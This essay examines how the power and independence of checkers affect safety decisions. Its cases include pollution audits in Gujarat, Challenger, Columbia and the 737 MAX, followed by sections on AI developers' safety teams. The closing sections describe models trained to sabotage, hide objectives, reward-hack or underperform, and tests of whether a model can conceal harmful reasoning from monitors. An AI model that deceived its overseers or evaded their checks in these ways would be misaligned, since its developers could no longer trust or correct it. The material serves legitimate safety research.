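The system already had safeguards, but each plant still chose its next auditor. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports.

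The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of them, selected at random, carried on as before. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
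- In the second year, they paid for accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also had the colleges re-measure pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning their auditors. The auditors had reported that only 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney gases, but the re-measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings, but only 19 per cent of the re-measurements, fell in a narrow band just below the limit, where a false figure was unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal.

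Under the new system, false reports of compliance were about 80 per cent less common. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new one. The improvement therefore came from the same firms telling the truth more often when the plant couldn't choose them and somebody might check their work, not from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

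About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and almost all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The size of the average reduction is also uncertain, because a few plants under the old system had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings lowered the estimate to 0.11.

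The regulator mostly reserved serious penalties for extreme violations, which probably explains why only the worst polluters cleaned up. When its own inspectors found a plant less than 50 per cent over the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10 per cent of cases. For plants more than ten times over the limit, it did so in over 70 per cent. An honest audit gave a plant little reason to change if a serious penalty was unlikely.

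### Which change made the difference?

Every plant under the new system got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. The researchers had too few plants to test the parts separately, and some parts would probably fail alone. A plant could bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody re-measured the pollution. Re-measurement would have less effect if auditors still needed to please plants to be rehired.

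Auditors under the new system reported higher pollution from the start, before bonuses tied their pay to accuracy, so the bonuses can't explain the whole effect. When the bonuses began, the readings these auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group. This suggests the bonuses helped, but the researchers didn't randomise who got them, and something else that changed for those plants at the start of the year could have caused the rise.

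The evidence that re-measurement also mattered is weaker. Late in the experiment, firms reported more accurately at plants under the old system if one of their readings had recently been re-measured, presumably because they realised that those plants could now be checked too.

The new system didn't clearly increase the number of plants that submitted an audit, and about 30 per cent still filed nothing each year. Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty plants were among them. They tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. But the experiment lasted only two years, and they warn that the people who re-measured the plants' pollution might eventually collude with the auditors.

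### Bias without dishonesty

An auditor in Gujarat who wrote down a reading without taking a sample knew it was false. Accountants who audit companies can deceive themselves more easily, because much of their work is judgement, such as deciding whether a customer who is six months late will ever pay. Their clients hire them, pay them and can fire them. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, argues that bias prevents these accountants from being impartial, without accusing them of corruption.

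Soon after the energy company Enron collapsed, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002) argued in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* that even the most honest and careful auditor can distort a company's figures without meaning to, because bookkeeping is often subjective and accounting firms are close to their clients. An auditor who hopes that a client is healthy may accept a reassuring explanation at once but ask for more evidence when the news is bad. Each decision can seem fair to her, even if all of them favour the client. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals, often without their realising it.

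Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people believe the biased judgements they make. Participants connected to an interested party made judgements that favoured that party. Their private judgements showed the same bias as their public statements, even when they had a clear incentive to be objective. The researchers concluded that participants believed their biased assessments, since people who were only saying what the party wanted to hear should have judged more fairly in private.

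Bonuses and fines can persuade someone who knows the truth to report it, but this finding implies that they are less useful when a person has already convinced herself of something false. The Gujarat bonuses applied to readings that a second team could check with the same equipment within weeks, whereas nobody can re-measure an accountant's opinion that a late customer will pay.

Bazerman and colleagues therefore wanted to change the relationship between auditors and clients. According to Martin's summary of their article, they proposed audit contracts with a fixed term and a fee set in advance. The client couldn't dismiss the auditor during the contract or rehire the same firm afterwards. Accounting firms would also give up consulting and tax work, and auditors would have to wait at least five years before taking a job with a client. Gujarat's three-year limit suggests that rotation alone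 is not enough. If the client chooses each new auditor, every firm that wants the job still has a reason to seem lenient.

Credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, have a similar conflict when the borrower pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite two 2011 studies of this conflict. Griffin and Tang compared two teams that had judged the same kind of complex debt at one agency. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more commercially minded team that issued them. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the borrower-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Neither comparison shows whether the analysts knew they were being generous.

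### Nuclear operators as hostages

If reviewers tend to be lenient when they benefit from approving a project, they should be stricter when they would bear some of the loss from its failure. The American nuclear industry tried something like this after a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down in March 1979. By the end of that year, the companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants.

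In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees describes how the nuclear industry's safety standards changed after the Three Mile Island accident. As the title suggests, each operator's future depended on the others, because a disaster at the worst plant could turn the public against nuclear power and close well-run plants too.

The operators were also linked financially. The Price-Anderson Act, which covers liability for nuclear accidents, requires all reactor owners to contribute if the damage exceeds the insurance of the plant where the accident happened. Jack Devanney, who writes a blog about nuclear power, says this made the plants one another's insurers and calls the arrangement a "suicide pact". But in 1979 the law capped the contribution at $5 million per reactor for each accident. That was small compared with the cost of a reactor its owner could no longer run, so the threat of closure was probably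 a stronger motive.

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team, which includes experienced staff from other companies, spends about two weeks watching operators and maintenance crews at work, then reports to the plant's managers and grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps its reports confidential, but chief executives learn one another's grades at an annual meeting. An executive whose plant got a bad grade has to face people whose own companies the plant is putting at risk. The grades can also affect a plant's insurance premiums, and Devanney says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

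The plants fund INPO themselves, but it has less reason than Gujarat's auditors to be lenient. A plant can't switch to a more lenient institute, and the other members who pay for INPO would suffer if it went easy on a dangerous plant. In the 1980s, most electricity companies were regional monopolies, so an operator could admit its problems to the others without losing customers to them. Companies that compete directly would find this harder.

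Peer pressure had limits even then. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its managers to fix the problems. In March 1987, the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then condemned the company's management in a letter, and the chief executive left the following year. The other companies' disapproval seems to have worked better once the government had acted.

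### Did INPO make plants safer?

Rees concluded that self-regulation can be remarkably effective, contrary to conventional wisdom, and called INPO's version "communitarian regulation". The industry's record improved. In 1980, American reactors produced less than 60 per cent of the electricity they would have produced at full power all year. By 2000, they produced nearly 90 per cent. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from several per reactor each year to fewer than one.

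It is hard to know how much of this to credit to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and competition in electricity markets in the 1990s rewarded plants that ran reliably. Every operator joined INPO, so there were no similar plants outside it for comparison. Reliable running is also only an indirect sign of safety, since a plant with a fault can keep running if nobody shuts it down to inspect it.

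The second possibility nearly caused a disaster at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a lining about a centimetre thick held in the high-pressure cooling water.

The leak had gone on for years. Staff had seen acid deposits on the lid but hadn't removed them all, and the company had repeatedly put off a change that would have made the lid easier to inspect. INPO's teams visited the plant during those years, but the corrosion continued. NRC staff considered ordering the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but let it run until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later found that they did so in large part to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

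One failure among about a hundred reactors shows that a stake in avoiding disaster isn't enough, though it doesn't show that peer inspection is useless. The owner had more to lose than anyone else in the industry and still postponed the work. A shutdown has a certain and immediate cost, while an accident may never happen, and years of running without trouble can make one seem less likely than it is. Many people in the industry also believed that acid on a hot lid would dry into harmless crystals. Inspectors from other plants were likely to share that mistake, however much they wanted to prevent an accident.

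### Having to explain a judgement

A reviewer may also have her reputation at stake, because she expects to explain her judgement to somebody else, which psychologists call accountability. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on how accountability affects judgements and choices, including when it reduces bias and when it makes bias worse. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. People think more self-critically when they expect to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and are under no pressure to justify something they have already said or done.

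An earlier experiment shows why these conditions matter. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their views on four controversial policies, including capital punishment. Some participants expected to remain anonymous. Others expected to defend their views to another participant, whom the experimenters described as liberal, as conservative or not at all. Some participants wrote down their thoughts before taking a position, and others afterwards.

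The researchers scored each person on how many sides of the issue they considered and how well they connected those sides. Someone who wrote only that killing is always wrong would score lower than someone who weighed the victims' anger against the risk of executing an innocent person.

In the experiment, people who knew their listener's politics shifted their views towards the listener's. Those who didn't know thought about the issues in more complex ways, provided they hadn't yet taken a position. People who had already taken one mostly looked for reasons why they were right. Complex thinking isn't necessarily accurate, and the experiment couldn't measure accuracy because the policy questions had no agreed answer.

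The results suggest that the timing of a review affects how useful it is. A manager who knows that she will face questions before she settles on a plan has reason to look for its weaknesses. If the review comes after she has announced the launch date, she will probably prepare a defence. Job insecurity may make her more defensive. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision-makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when they had little job security and answered to a sceptical board.

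Organisations also have to decide whether to judge people by how they work or by how often they are right. Tetlock and Mellers discuss this choice for intelligence analysts in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*. People can manipulate measures of results. Managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who earned bonuses only if profits rose, changed the timing of shipments and paid for services before receiving them. Rules about method can turn into a ritual, as when a nurse ticks off a surgical checklist before the team is ready. Rewarding results can help dissenters, because the organisation can compensate them later if their unpopular view turns out to be right.

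Experiments have had mixed results on whether people judge better when they must answer for their method rather than their results. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports that answering for the method led to better judgements, but only in fairly simple tasks where each clue adds or subtracts a fixed amount, as when every extra bedroom raises the estimated price of a house by the same sum. The advantage disappeared when the meaning of one clue depended on the others. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, having to explain a method lowered people's confidence but didn't make their judgements more accurate.

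Pressure can also change which mistakes people make without making them better at spotting the truth. Tetlock and Mellers imagine three analysts who are equally good at telling whether a country is secretly building nuclear weapons. The analyst who is most afraid of missing a real programme will accuse more innocent countries than the other two.

A reviewer who shares the loss from failure but gets no bonus when a sound project goes ahead (B is zero in the earlier formula) is safest objecting to everything. The Gujarat scheme avoided this problem by paying auditors for accuracy, which gave them no reason to exaggerate a plant's pollution.

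## Authority: how a warning does or does not change a decision

Work may go ahead even after a reviewer reports a flaw. Of the three links described earlier (noticing, voicing and changing), the last two depend largely on who can stop the work and what happens to people who ask to stop it. Accident inquiries give the fullest accounts of both because investigators can question everyone involved and read their messages.

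### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and cold made the rubber too stiff to close the gap quickly.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had feared this the day before and tried to stop the launch, according to the Presidential Commission that investigated the accident. On the afternoon of 27 January, the engineers learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest earlier flight, with O-rings at 53°F (12°C), more soot had got past the first seal than on any other flight.

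At 8.45 that evening, they presented their charts by telephone to managers at the launch site and at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster project. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F.

The NASA managers objected. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project's manager, thought Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that it might keep the shuttle on the ground until April.

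Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Arnold Thompson and Roger Boisjoly, kept arguing against the launch, one with a sketch of the joint and the other with photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw they weren't persuading anyone. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, said it was time for a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without polling the engineers. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

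Hardy's remark had in effect given Thiokol a veto, since the company could have stopped the launch by repeating its first recommendation. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed the recommendation to accommodate a major customer. Like Gujarat's pollution auditors, they were giving their judgment to a client whose business they wanted to keep.

The burden of proof had also moved, and whoever bears it will usually lose when the evidence is inconclusive. Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that night its staff felt they had to show that it wasn't. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. Nobody could have, because the joints had held on every earlier flight.

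The warning went no higher. Mulloy and his superior telephoned the shuttle programme's manager, Arnold Aldrich, at about 11.30 p.m. to discuss rough seas where ships would recover the boosters. They did not mention the O-rings, which Mulloy considered a matter for his own level. The launch director later testified that he would not have launched if he had known of Thiokol's concern.

### What the data showed

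The engineers' case was weaker that night than it looks now. When the NASA managers asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F, so cold was not the only cause.

The managers looked only at the flights with damaged O-rings, and those showed no clear pattern. The Presidential Commission later added the flights without damage. O-rings had heat damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all four of the flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the four coldest flights would all have been among the seven with damage only about once in 300 times.

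That calculation slightly overstates the case, because the Commission chose the dividing line after the accident. It also can't show how a joint would behave at 26°F, far below the temperature of any earlier flight. But the figures were available on the night, and looking at the undamaged flights would have made the engineers' argument much stronger. Part of the failure was therefore that people missed this evidence, as well as failing to act on the warning.

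### How damage came to seem normal

The booster's designers had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. When it did, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount of damage they would accept. In 1984, Marshall told senior officials that gas could burn at most 0.090 inches into a ring and that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 5 per cent.

The paperwork gradually hid the problem. In July 1985, after a worse case of damage, Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, which was supposed to stop flights until NASA dealt with the fault. He then waived it for six launches in a row, without Aldrich's knowledge. That December, Thiokol asked NASA to mark the O-ring problem as closed, although its engineers were still looking for a solution. Brian Russell, the engineer who made the request, said he did it "because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, somebody at Marshall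 marked the problem closed, so it didn't come up in the final reviews. Mulloy later called the closure a mistake.

In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. In her account, engineers and managers took each safe return with damaged seals as evidence that the damage was acceptable, and agreed to keep flying. She rejected the idea that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Both groups were mostly following NASA's rules, including an expectation that technical arguments would rest on numbers, which is partly why Boisjoly's photographs had so little influence.

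The Commission put more blame on Marshall's managers for keeping problems to themselves. If managers were holding back bad news, a new reporting channel would help. It would help less if nearly everyone had come to see the damage as normal, and in that case an inspector from the same group might also have approved the launch. Thiokol's engineers had gone along with earlier flights but opposed this one, which is evidence for both explanations.

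### Columbia's missing pictures

After Challenger, NASA set up a new safety office at its headquarters. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) explains why the office didn't work as the Rogers Commission had intended. Its head had no direct authority over safety staff elsewhere in the agency, and most of those staff still got their funding from the programmes they were checking. Government auditors pointed out the funding problem in 1990, but NASA didn't fix it.

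On 16 January 2003, a large piece of foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank and hit the shuttle's left wing. Engineers who studied the launch film couldn't see how much damage it had done, so they asked for pictures of the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three separate requests. By the afternoon of the second day, before anyone had analysed the impact, senior managers had agreed that it posed no danger.

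Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, told colleagues that they could do little about any damage. Most of her questions were about whether the foam would delay the next flight. On 22 January she ended the search for pictures, after asking around and finding nobody who would call them a formal requirement. The engineers who wanted them had gone through their own department, not through the mission's chain of command. One of them, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible, but he never sent it to the managers.

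As with Challenger, the burden of proof was on the people who were worried. They had to show that the wing was in danger before they could get the pictures, which they couldn't do without the pictures themselves. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. The Board found that the safety staff on the mission's teams had been largely silent throughout.

According to Furniss, the Board's chairman, Hal Gehman, told Congress a few months later that nobody knew whether the pictures would have changed the outcome. A study for the Board then concluded that rescuing the crew with another shuttle would have been very difficult but possible if NASA had recognised the damage early.

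### An independent technical authority

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent engineering authority, paid for by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would set technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Only this authority could grant waivers. In 2002, a task force had suggested a simpler arrangement in which a safety office would hold one of three "keys" needed for a launch.

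Control of waivers has an advantage over a veto on launch day, because it applies before a crew is waiting. An independent authority could have confronted the O-ring problem in the summer of 1985. The Board took its model partly from the US Navy, where managers of submarine programmes can't relax a safety requirement on their own. It also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit organisation that independently verifies rockets for the Air Force. Launches in the Air Force programme failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. However, the figures came from an Aerospace Corporation briefing, and the two groups may have flown different rockets.

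NASA first gave the authority to its chief engineer, who appointed specialists with the power to refuse waivers. It later moved much of that power to engineers at its field centres who reported outside the projects they checked. BTW Media reports that an independent task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations the Board wanted carried out before the next flight. On that flight, in July 2005, the shuttle also shed a large piece of foam, and NASA grounded the fleet again.

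A year later, the chief engineer and the head of safety both voted against the next launch because they worried about foam in another place. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their reasons and overruled them. They didn't appeal, partly because the crew could shelter at the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The dissent reached the top this time, unlike in 1986 and 2003, but the checkers still had no veto. The shuttle landed safely, but that doesn't prove Griffin was right, just as Challenger's earlier landings hadn't proved the O-rings safe.

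### Boeing employees working for the regulator

The Boeing 737 MAX had a system called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the aircraft was pitched up too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and its response to false readings helped cause two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Regulators delegate such work because manufacturers have more staff and know their own designs better. Since 2009, Boeing had selected and managed these employees itself. Their unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw it had about 45.

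The fullest American inquiry is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic majority staff of the House Transportation Committee. Business Jet Traveler reports that the committee documented several cases in which representatives didn't pass safety information to the FAA. One raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016, but the company didn't change the design adequately and the FAA never heard about the concerns.

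Boeing had surveyed its representatives the same year. Of those who replied, 39 per cent said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2019, an international panel of regulators also found signs of undue pressure. The survey shows that many of the people the FAA relied on to report problems were afraid to do so, although it can't show that pressure changed any particular decision.

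The FAA didn't always act on warnings that reached it, either. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020), the committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". One such dispute, over protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris, was unrelated to the crashes. The FAA's failure on MCAS was partly a failure to notice the problem, because important FAA engineers didn't know that Boeing had made the system more powerful late in its development.

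In December 2020, Congress changed the law to require the FAA to approve the people who act for it at companies like Boeing. These people can contact FAA-assigned advisers directly, and supervisors who interfere with their work face fines. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems like MCAS, and employees who report problems have more legal protection.

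The same law required an expert review, which appeared in February 2024. It found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities to interfere with its representatives or retaliate against them. The representatives could contact the regulator directly, but managers could still retaliate through pay and through the rankings that decided who would lose work first.

### Can people learn to speak up?

Amy Edmondson studied drug errors in eight hospital units in the 1990s, expecting the best-run teams to make the fewest. They had the highest recorded rates. A second researcher, who didn't know the rates, visited the units and found that staff in those with more recorded errors talked about mistakes more openly. The better teams were therefore probably reporting more errors rather than making more. Edmondson had no independent count of errors, and eight units is a small sample, but the result suggests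 that managers who punished units for high error counts would discourage honest reporting.

In 1999 Amy Edmondson published a study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams whose members thought it safe to ask questions and admit mistakes did more to learn from those mistakes and received higher performance ratings. The study can't show whether the sense of safety or the better performance came first, since a successful team may find it easier to talk about its failures.

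Since around 1980, airlines have tried to teach junior crew members to speak up and captains to listen, through courses called crew resource management. The courses followed crashes in which junior crew members had noticed a problem but didn't press the captain. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 accounts of such training in 2001. Trainees liked it, their attitudes improved and they generally behaved better in simulators. The researchers couldn't tell whether it prevented accidents, which are too rare for most studies to measure.

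Hospitals offer a better test of outcomes, and there the results are mixed:

- In a randomised experiment published in 2016, Daniel Raemer and colleagues gave practising anaesthetists a workshop on speaking up, then put them in a simulated operation where colleagues made questionable decisions. They challenged those decisions no more than anaesthetists who hadn't had the workshop.
- A trial published in 2007 randomly assigned 15 hospitals to train their maternity staff in teamwork or to wait. Trained teams began emergency caesareans about 12 minutes sooner, but there was no significant difference in harm to mothers and babies. The estimate was imprecise, so the trial could have missed a real benefit.
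- At American veterans' hospitals, surgical deaths fell by 18 per cent in 74 that had trained their teams and by 7 per cent in 34 that hadn't. Nobody assigned the hospitals at random, and the programme also included briefings, checklists and coaching.

Training alone may change what people think more than what they do. It also wouldn't have helped Boisjoly, who repeatedly warned people who had the power to ignore him.

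### Four ways to give a checker power

An organisation can give a checker several kinds of power, whether the decision is about launching a shuttle or releasing an AI model.

| Power | What it does | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Work stops until the checker agrees | Needless delay, and pressure on whoever holds the veto |
| Escalation to a board | A dispute goes to people above the project | Senior managers' time, and detail lost on the way up |
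| Compulsory written reply | The decision-maker must accept the warning or explain why not | Paperwork, and polished excuses |
| Public report | Outsiders learn about the problem | Secrecy, and efforts to improve the figures instead of the work |

A veto gives a warning the most formal authority, but people may not use it. Airlines tell pilots to abandon a landing if the aircraft is too fast, too high or out of line with the runway near the ground, and either pilot can call for this. The Flight Safety Foundation reported in 2017 that crews abandoned only about 3 per cent of these unstable approaches.

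How well escalation works depends on how much of the warning reaches the people making the decision. During Columbia's flight, engineers gave a 40-minute briefing on the foam strike, but the mission management team heard only a three-minute version. A board is more useful if the person who disagrees can address it directly.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transportation accidents in the United States, can't enforce its recommendations, so it relies on written replies. The Secretary of Transportation must answer each recommendation addressed to the department within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. The board says that recipients adopt about four in five of its recommendations. That is encouraging, though a new warning label counts as much as a redesigned aircraft in that figure.

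Public reports can change behaviour for the worse. The economist David Dranove and colleagues found that after New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgeons' patients, surgeons operated on healthier patients and results for the sickest got worse. Publication can also make people less willing to write down their doubts.

A completed review with any of these powers may reassure people without correcting anything. The papers from Challenger's readiness reviews formed a stack several inches thick, and none mentioned the O-ring problem. Senior officials who saw all the signatures had reason to feel safer than if there had been no review.

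### The warnings nobody investigates

Delaying in response to a warning can be worth the cost even if most warnings are wrong. Suppose that one warning in 50 is right, that each delay costs £1 million and that ignoring a correct warning costs £1 billion. Ignoring a warning then costs £20 million on average, so the organisation should heed every one. If only one in 5,000 were right, ignoring a warning would cost £200,000 on average, so the organisation should usually carry on.

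The decision therefore depends on how often warnings are right. Accident reports can't provide that figure because, as with red teams, hardly anyone reviews the warnings that came before a success. If Challenger had landed safely, the teleconference might have been remembered as NASA sensibly resisting an overcautious contractor. Officials who later testified that they would have stopped the launch already knew how it had ended, so their testimony is weak evidence of what they would have done.

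The shuttle also had many documented dangers. By the time of the Columbia accident, NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 components whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. A manager couldn't have grounded the shuttle for every one of them, and the accident reports don't show how to tell the urgent ones from the rest.

Airlines are closer to answering this question, because flight recorders capture unstable approaches that end safely as well as those that end in a crash. Most end safely, so a pilot who calls for another attempt will usually never know whether it was necessary. But an airline can compare thousands of landings from unstable approaches with normal ones and work out how much risk it avoids by requiring pilots to abandon unstable approaches.

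## Safety teams inside AI developers

AI developers employ safety teams to find and reduce dangers in their own models. Like Thiokol's engineers, these teams judge a product that their employer wants to launch, but their tests cost far less. They can run a model thousands of times before its release, and they can build a faulty model on purpose to find out whether they would notice the fault.

### What the teams do

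Safety teams test models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a biological weapon. Red-teaming at these companies usually means attacking a model's safeguards, for example by trying to talk it into answering a question it should refuse. In alignment testing, researchers look for signs that a model deceives people or pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They also look for reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without really doing it, as when it writes a program that passes the tests but doesn't work.

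Developers publish many of the results in a system card, a long document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's (2025) card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes the company's first detailed alignment assessment. Anthropic says the testing informed its decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than Sonnet 4.

Developers writing a risk report have to infer from results like these how dangerous a model is. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk of sabotage by Opus 4, meaning that the model acts on its own and against its developers' intentions in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible.

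The full report, which Anthropic (2025) finalised that October, examines nine routes to such a catastrophe, including sabotage of the company's safety research and leaks of its secrets. Much of the argument rests on three claims about Opus 4:

- It was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes.
- It couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

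In one test of the second claim, researchers gave models an ordinary task and a harmful one to complete without getting caught. When Opus 4 wrote out its reasoning first, it couldn't avoid mentioning the harmful task, so it was easy to catch. The result was therefore reassuring partly because the model was bad at hiding what it was doing. Anthropic warned that models might fairly soon be able to subvert many of its tests, and the models on sale a year later were much more capable.

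### Who decides on release

Safety teams mostly advise, and senior managers decide. Under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership then decides, and the board can reverse its decision. Anthropic's policy at the time gave the decision to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer", Jared Kaplan, who was also a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. Kaplan knew the models very well, but he lacked the managerial independence that engineering standards call for in a checker. Neither policy gave the testers the kind of power that the Columbia accident investigators wanted for NASA's technical authority.

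Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company and choose some of its directors. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the trust could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not.

### Searching for a planted objective

The best evidence on whether insiders can find a hidden fault comes from a 2025 exercise at Anthropic. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed errors in the system that scored its answers. For example, the model had learned that the system gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. Four teams then examined the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

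Three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (2026). Those three could study the model's internal workings and search its training data. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and it failed. With only four teams, skill or luck could explain the difference, but it fits another result cited in *AuditBench*, in which investigators who could only exchange messages with models couldn't identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming on tests. Access to a model's internal workings and training data is the main advantage an internal team has over outsiders, and a company can remove much of that advantage by giving outsiders the same access.

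The exercise may have been too easy. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, was not surprised that auditors caught behaviour so broad, common and easy to trigger, especially when they had the training data (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). METR was unsure whether Anthropic would catch subtler or rarer behaviour.

Anthropic's researchers later gave the same puzzle to AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent working alone solved it 13 per cent of the time. It tended to fixate on its early guesses, as people do. Running many agents at once and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Four agents would do about as well if their failures were independent and someone could always recognise a correct answer (1 − 0.87⁴ is about 0.43), so the larger group probably shared blind spots, lost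 some correct answers when combining findings, or both.

A test closer to ordinary practice followed in January 2026. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent held thousands of test conversations with the models, using the same settings as a real pre-release audit. Sam Bowman, who plays a similar role in real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

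He classified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage at 97 per cent or higher for each of the three saboteurs, and below 50 per cent for both harmless models. Random guessing would get all five right about once in 32 attempts. Unlike many planted-error studies, this one also checked for false alarms, but two harmless models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate.

The agent's overall findings exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always described the sabotage correctly, but that evidence disappeared when the agent combined thousands of notes into a summary and a set of average scores. The engineers' briefing on Columbia's foam strike was condensed in a similar way before it reached the mission managers. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading some of the most suspicious conversations himself.

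Treutlein and colleagues didn't train the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the result is only weak evidence about models that would. But even the harmless versions behaved worse than the models Anthropic sells, which made the saboteurs harder to identify.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, to test auditors on a wider range of faults. They designed the models not to disclose these behaviours when asked, because disclosure would make the faults too easy to find. With more models, researchers can compare auditing tools properly. But someone has to think of a fault before planting it, so no number of planted faults can measure how well a company would find a danger that nobody there has imagined.

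### Two reviews of one risk report

Anthropic asked two groups to review its pilot risk report. One was its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, which had the same information as the people who wrote the report and did its own analysis of many of the results, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. The other was METR, which had no financial relationship with Anthropic. METR received an unredacted copy and could ask the staff questions. It had signed a non-disclosure agreement, so Anthropic checked its review for confidential material before publication but made no changes.

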